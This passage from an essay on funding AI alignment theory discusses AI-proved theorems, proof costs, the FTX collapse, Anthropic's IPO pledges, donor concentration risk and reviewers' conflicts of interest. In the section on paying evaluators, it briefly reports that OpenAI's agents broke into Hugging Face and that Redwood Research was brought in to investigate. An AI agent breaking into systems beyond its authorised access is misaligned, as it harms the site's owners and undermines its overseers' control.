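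*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals written by six models with human papers from 2026. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, using only literature available in 2025. They often chose the same general topics and methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

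### What cheaper proofs do to the budget

AI is much better at proving theorems than these results on research judgement might suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scoring 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions the announcement of a proof made with Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

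The Riemann hypothesis is also relevant to an example ARC uses to explain its method. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average of these values. Suppose someone checks 10,000 random numbers and finds 5,050 with a value of +1 and 4,950 with a value of −1. The sample average is 100/10,000, or 0.01.

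ARC instead starts by assuming that the two cases balance and that checking one number gives no information about the others. The 100 extra even cases then change the average by only 100/2³⁰, about one ten-millionth. This estimate is far better if the assumptions are right. Mathematicians had already proved that the cases balance, and ARC noted that its other assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

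A proof of the hypothesis therefore strengthens the case for ARC's estimate, but it doesn't show how to find the structure inside a trained network. ARC still has to decide what "structure" should mean before an AI can prove anything useful about it. Resolution's founders likewise think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems are not yet as good at it as the best researchers.

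Cheaper proofs can reduce theory's costs, but people would still have to choose definitions and check relevance. Suppose one useful result takes 500 hours of that work and another 500 hours of proving. At $150 an hour, each half costs $75,000. If AI does the proving for $5,000, the total falls from $150,000 to $80,000.

| | People do the proving | AI does the proving |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one result | $150,000 | $80,000 |
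| Cost of 200 results | $30 million | $16 million |
| Cost of 500 results | $75 million | $40 million |

If the field needs only 200 results, it can save $14 million. But a donor who used to pay for 200 might decide to fund 500 at the lower price, and would then spend $10 million more than before. Proofs that cost almost nothing can also create more work for people. If an AI proved 10,000 theorems, and researchers spent ten hours on each one deciding whether it mattered, the reviews would cost $15 million.

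The budget could therefore rise if there are many good questions to answer and enough people to choose them. It could fall if alignment needs only a few central results, or if AI learns to choose the questions too. Hobbhahn's scheme of staged grants would let donors find out which is happening before they pay for large-scale computing.

Christiano thinks it is risky for donors to wait until AI can do theory well and cheaply, because AI systems may still be poor at conceptual research when it is most needed, and few experts will have time to correct them. Resolution hopes to record how good researchers choose problems and use that data to improve the models' judgement. Reducing the risk and collecting the data both require paying experienced theorists now, even if AI later takes over much of their work.

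## How dependable is the money?

Resolution accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of theory funding in 2026 on the wide count, so the field would shrink quickly if Coefficient Giving stopped paying. A donor may stop by choice, as Good Ventures did in several areas in 2024, or run out of money, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

### What the FTX collapse cost

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year and up to $1 billion (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). Its staff resigned together as FTX failed, and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to pay many grants it had already committed to (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

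The collapse also hurt people who had already received their money. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, some university researchers never received promised funds, while others tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

ARC is the clearest case of a theory group affected by FTX's failure. It had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. According to a copy of its statement on Longterm Wiki, ARC said it would return the full amount because it had decided that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. The grant would have paid for five to ten months of work at ARC's estimated 2024 spending rate. Open Philanthropy awarded ARC the same sum in the month FTX failed. The short award text doesn't describe the grant as a replacement, but ARC was fortunate to have a second large donor. Independent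 theorists who had never taken FTX money probably suffered too, because more applicants turned to the LTFF.

A multi-year grant gave little protection when FTX failed. The newsroom ProPublica had by then received only $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, and it gave that money back, according to PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*.

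### Money from Anthropic

The next large source may be Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The promises are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* ("Why Anthropic's IPO is leading to a charity boom") points out.

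Other staff have also pledged shares. Anthropic matches longer-serving employees' donated shares three to one and newer employees' one to one. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company will add $53 billion. Anthropic is also putting 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each, into a Public Benefit Fund. These three amounts add up to the $156 billion in the title, a total that evidently leaves out most of the founders' pledge.

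Little of this wealth has changed hands. The main known exception is a batch of shares that employees donated in August 2026. Anthropic matched them with about 28 million shares worth $2 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The employees' own gifts were worth between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion, depending on how many donors qualified for a three-to-one match. Even this money may not have reached working charities, because some donors use funds that hold a gift until the donor recommends a recipient.

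Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price may be very different by then. The shares ended their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), but fell below $83 by the following Tuesday. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the largest listings ever, in which the shares of more than half the companies fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year.

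### The other growing funders

The OpenAI Foundation had announced about $130 million in grants by mid-2026 and planned to give away $1 billion that year across all its causes. Manifund's figure of $250 million is only an estimate of how much of that $1 billion would go to AI safety. Christiano sits on the foundation's board, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), so at least one board member understands theory very well. But he returned to ARC as its director in 2026, so he would have a conflict of interest if ARC asked for a grant.

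Longview is harder to assess because it mostly advises other donors. Its total for reducing AI risk was $266 million between 2018 and June 2026, but those donors can take their money elsewhere. Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, in grants of $100,000 to $15 million. It finds most of its grantees itself and doesn't answer most unsolicited proposals, so a theorist it doesn't know has little chance of getting a grant.

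| Source | Already given | Pledged or planned | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | No total published | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the offer price | Depends on share price and whether they keep their promises |
| Anthropic's other staff, with company matching | $2 billion in matching shares, plus the staff's own gifts | About $76 billion | Depends on share price and whether staff keep their promises |
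| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | No total published | 5% of the company, about $80 billion at $95 a share | A larger stake if the company's value rises enough |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $130 million by mid-2026 | $1 billion in 2026, all causes | $250 million for AI safety in 2026 |
| Longview | $266 million for AI risk since 2018 | No total published | $200 million to $350 million in 2026, by Manifund's successive estimates |
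| Macroscopic | About $30 million in 2025 | Up to $100 million in 2026 | – |

The specific commitments announced so far are for subjects other than theory. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. Macroscopic is helping with a funding call worth about $10 million, described in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which covers what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. Some theorists may have received smaller gifts privately, especially through Longview. The clearest support for theory from this side of the industry is still the money Anthropic and OpenAI themselves gave to the Alignment Project, though only part of it pays for theory.

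The broadest and least certain forecast comes from Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, who expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. OpenAI may not list until 2027 or later. Still, 0.1 per cent of $40 billion would be $40 million, more than the low estimate for all theory funding in 2026.

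Donors who want to support theory may struggle to find enough places to give. *The Flood*, by Leicht, predicts that newly rich lab employees who want to fund work on American AI policy will find only a handful of established groups. Leicht fears they will either give those groups more than they can use well or give nothing. Theory has the same problem, and its groups are smaller.

### Why many donors could lose money at once

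Having several donors protects a group only if the donors are unlikely to stop giving at the same time. Suppose a theory group gets a quarter of its income from each of four donors, and each has a 10 per cent chance of stopping within two years. The chance of losing all four is 1 in 10,000 if their reasons for stopping are unrelated, but 1 in 10 if they would stop only because of a fall in AI shares that ruins them all. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the group is far more likely to close in the second.

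The donors who fund theory look more like the second case. Tallinn owns a large stake in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025. Macroscopic makes for-profit investments in the areas it works on, and these investments may include AI companies.

Borrowing makes such wealth more fragile. Aschenbrenner, who had criticised ARC's approach, later ran a hedge fund that invested in AI and was reportedly worth $45 billion at its peak. According to Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign*, the fund's main holdings fell by about 30 per cent in August 2026, and it had to sell its publicly traded shares because it had bought some of them with borrowed money. A donor with no debts could have waited for prices to recover.

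In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), asked how likely the frontier labs were to lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. He wrote his questions for a strategy meeting in October, and about five people commented. One, who was generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than Claude's estimate of 10 per cent. These are quick opinions, but a chance of 10 per cent or more is high enough for a small group to plan for.

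If the Public Benefit Fund's shares fell 80 per cent from the offer price, they would still be worth about $14 billion, more than 200 times the high estimate for theory in 2026. Theory would therefore still be affordable after a crash. The greater danger is that donors would protect the causes they care about most, and few of them have named theory as one.

#### Would the money matter less after a crash?

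One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might be fine for AI safety, because funding would be "worth much less in that world". If AI companies lost most of their value because progress had stalled, dangerous AI would probably be further away. Another commenter similarly concluded that AI systems would be much less likely to start rapidly improving themselves soon.

This argument is reasonable for emergency work, such as monitoring next year's models, but much weaker for theory. A stall would give theorists the time they lack now, but their donors would be poorer at the same time. If groups closed and their members took other jobs, the field might spend several of those extra years rebuilding.

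Anthropic's shares can also fall while AI keeps improving. Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Some investors already worry that cheaper open-source models will take Anthropic's customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. If they do, the shares could collapse because powerful AI has become cheap and widespread, which would also make safety research more urgent.

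### Paying the people who judge the companies

Much of the new money will come from the profits of companies that safety researchers are supposed to judge. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices.

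Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. It guards against the most direct conflict of interest by requiring that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviews. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

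A ban on financial interests covers reviewers who own shares, but probably not those who hope for another donation. A nonprofit could sell donated shares the day it received them and still know that a harsh report might reduce the value of next year's donation. Similarly, Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their Anthropic stake to avoid profiting personally, but the nonprofit that now holds it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

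Critics expect donors from the industry to avoid funding its strongest opponents. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. She is a disappointed applicant, and a funder could reject PauseAI for many other reasons. But donors can be biased without intending any harm, because people who chose to work at an AI company are likely to prefer research that assumes such companies can make AI safe.

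Defenders answer that these employees are among the few rich people who take the danger seriously. Leicht describes them as deeply convinced of AI's importance and mostly unhappy with how the American government has handled it. Karnofsky favours helping companies reduce risks in ways that don't slow them down, which they are more likely to adopt. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new diseases, adds that Anthropic's staff earned their shares legitimately. Even if AI companies collapsed, courts would have no reason to demand the donations back, which is what charities feared after FTX collapsed.

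Kaufman's argument about whether charities can keep the money is good, but it doesn't address whether the money influences them. The other arguments support accepting donations from lab employees as long as someone else funds the work those employees dislike.

Theorists face less pressure than evaluators because they seldom judge a particular product. A proof that a simplified training method works is unlikely to embarrass anyone. The conflict of interest becomes serious if theorists find an obstacle that defeats every method the companies use, which is the kind of result Irving hopes to publish. A theory group that relied on donations from Anthropic's employees would then have to announce that its donors' employer might be unable to make its main product safe. Readers can check a proof regardless of who paid for it, but they have to trust the group's judgement about whether it applies to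 real AI systems.

An independent panel can reduce a donor's influence over who receives money, as the Alignment Project's did. Donors can also pay into a shared fund, so no grantee depends on pleasing a single donor. Neither arrangement helps if most panel members work for AI companies or hope to.

### Endowments, longer grants and public money

An endowment would give theorists the most independence, since a donor who has handed over the money can't threaten to withdraw it. But covering the $90 million annual budget for 300 theorists would take an endowment of $2.25 billion if the field spent 4 per cent of it each year. If superintelligence arrives in two or three years, as Irving expects, the field would have spent only $180 million to $270 million of that on research by then.

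Even a broadly invested endowment would lose money in a crash. About 44 per cent of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depends on how well AI does, according to CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks*. If that part fell by 80 per cent and the rest kept its value, the endowment would lose about 35 per cent and could pay out $58 million a year instead of $90 million. If it were entirely in AI shares, it could pay out only $18 million. Corporate bonds offer less protection than usual because AI companies have become the bond market's biggest borrowers.

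Multi-year grants are cheaper, but they still depend on the donor unless the donor pays in advance or sets the money aside. Good Ventures held about $10 billion in November 2025, according to Observer, so Resolution's $160 million is less than 2 per cent of that. If Good Ventures' assets fell by 80 per cent, to $2 billion, it could still pay Resolution in full. But Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and biosecurity in 2026, and at that rate the $2 billion would last less than two years. Resolution would then have to compete with every other grantee for an extension.

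Whether a donor promises dollars or shares also determines who bears the loss if the shares fall. A donor who promised $10 million has to make up the difference, but a charity that was promised 100,000 shares receives less money.

Public money depends less on AI share prices, because governments can tax other industries and borrow. It can still stop for other reasons, as happened when the Alignment Project's second round did not open. That project also relies partly on the industry, since OpenAI alone supplied about a fifth of its money. If AI companies had to save money, they could easily cut their gifts to outside researchers.

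The best protection for most theory groups would be a reserve of about two years' spending, held in cash or short-term government bonds. It would give them time to find new donors after a crash and let them publish unwelcome results without worrying about next month's salaries. On the wide count, reserves for the whole field would cost about $70 million to $130 million, less than Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution. Donors who believe their AI shares may fall sharply have a good reason to fund these reserves while prices are high.
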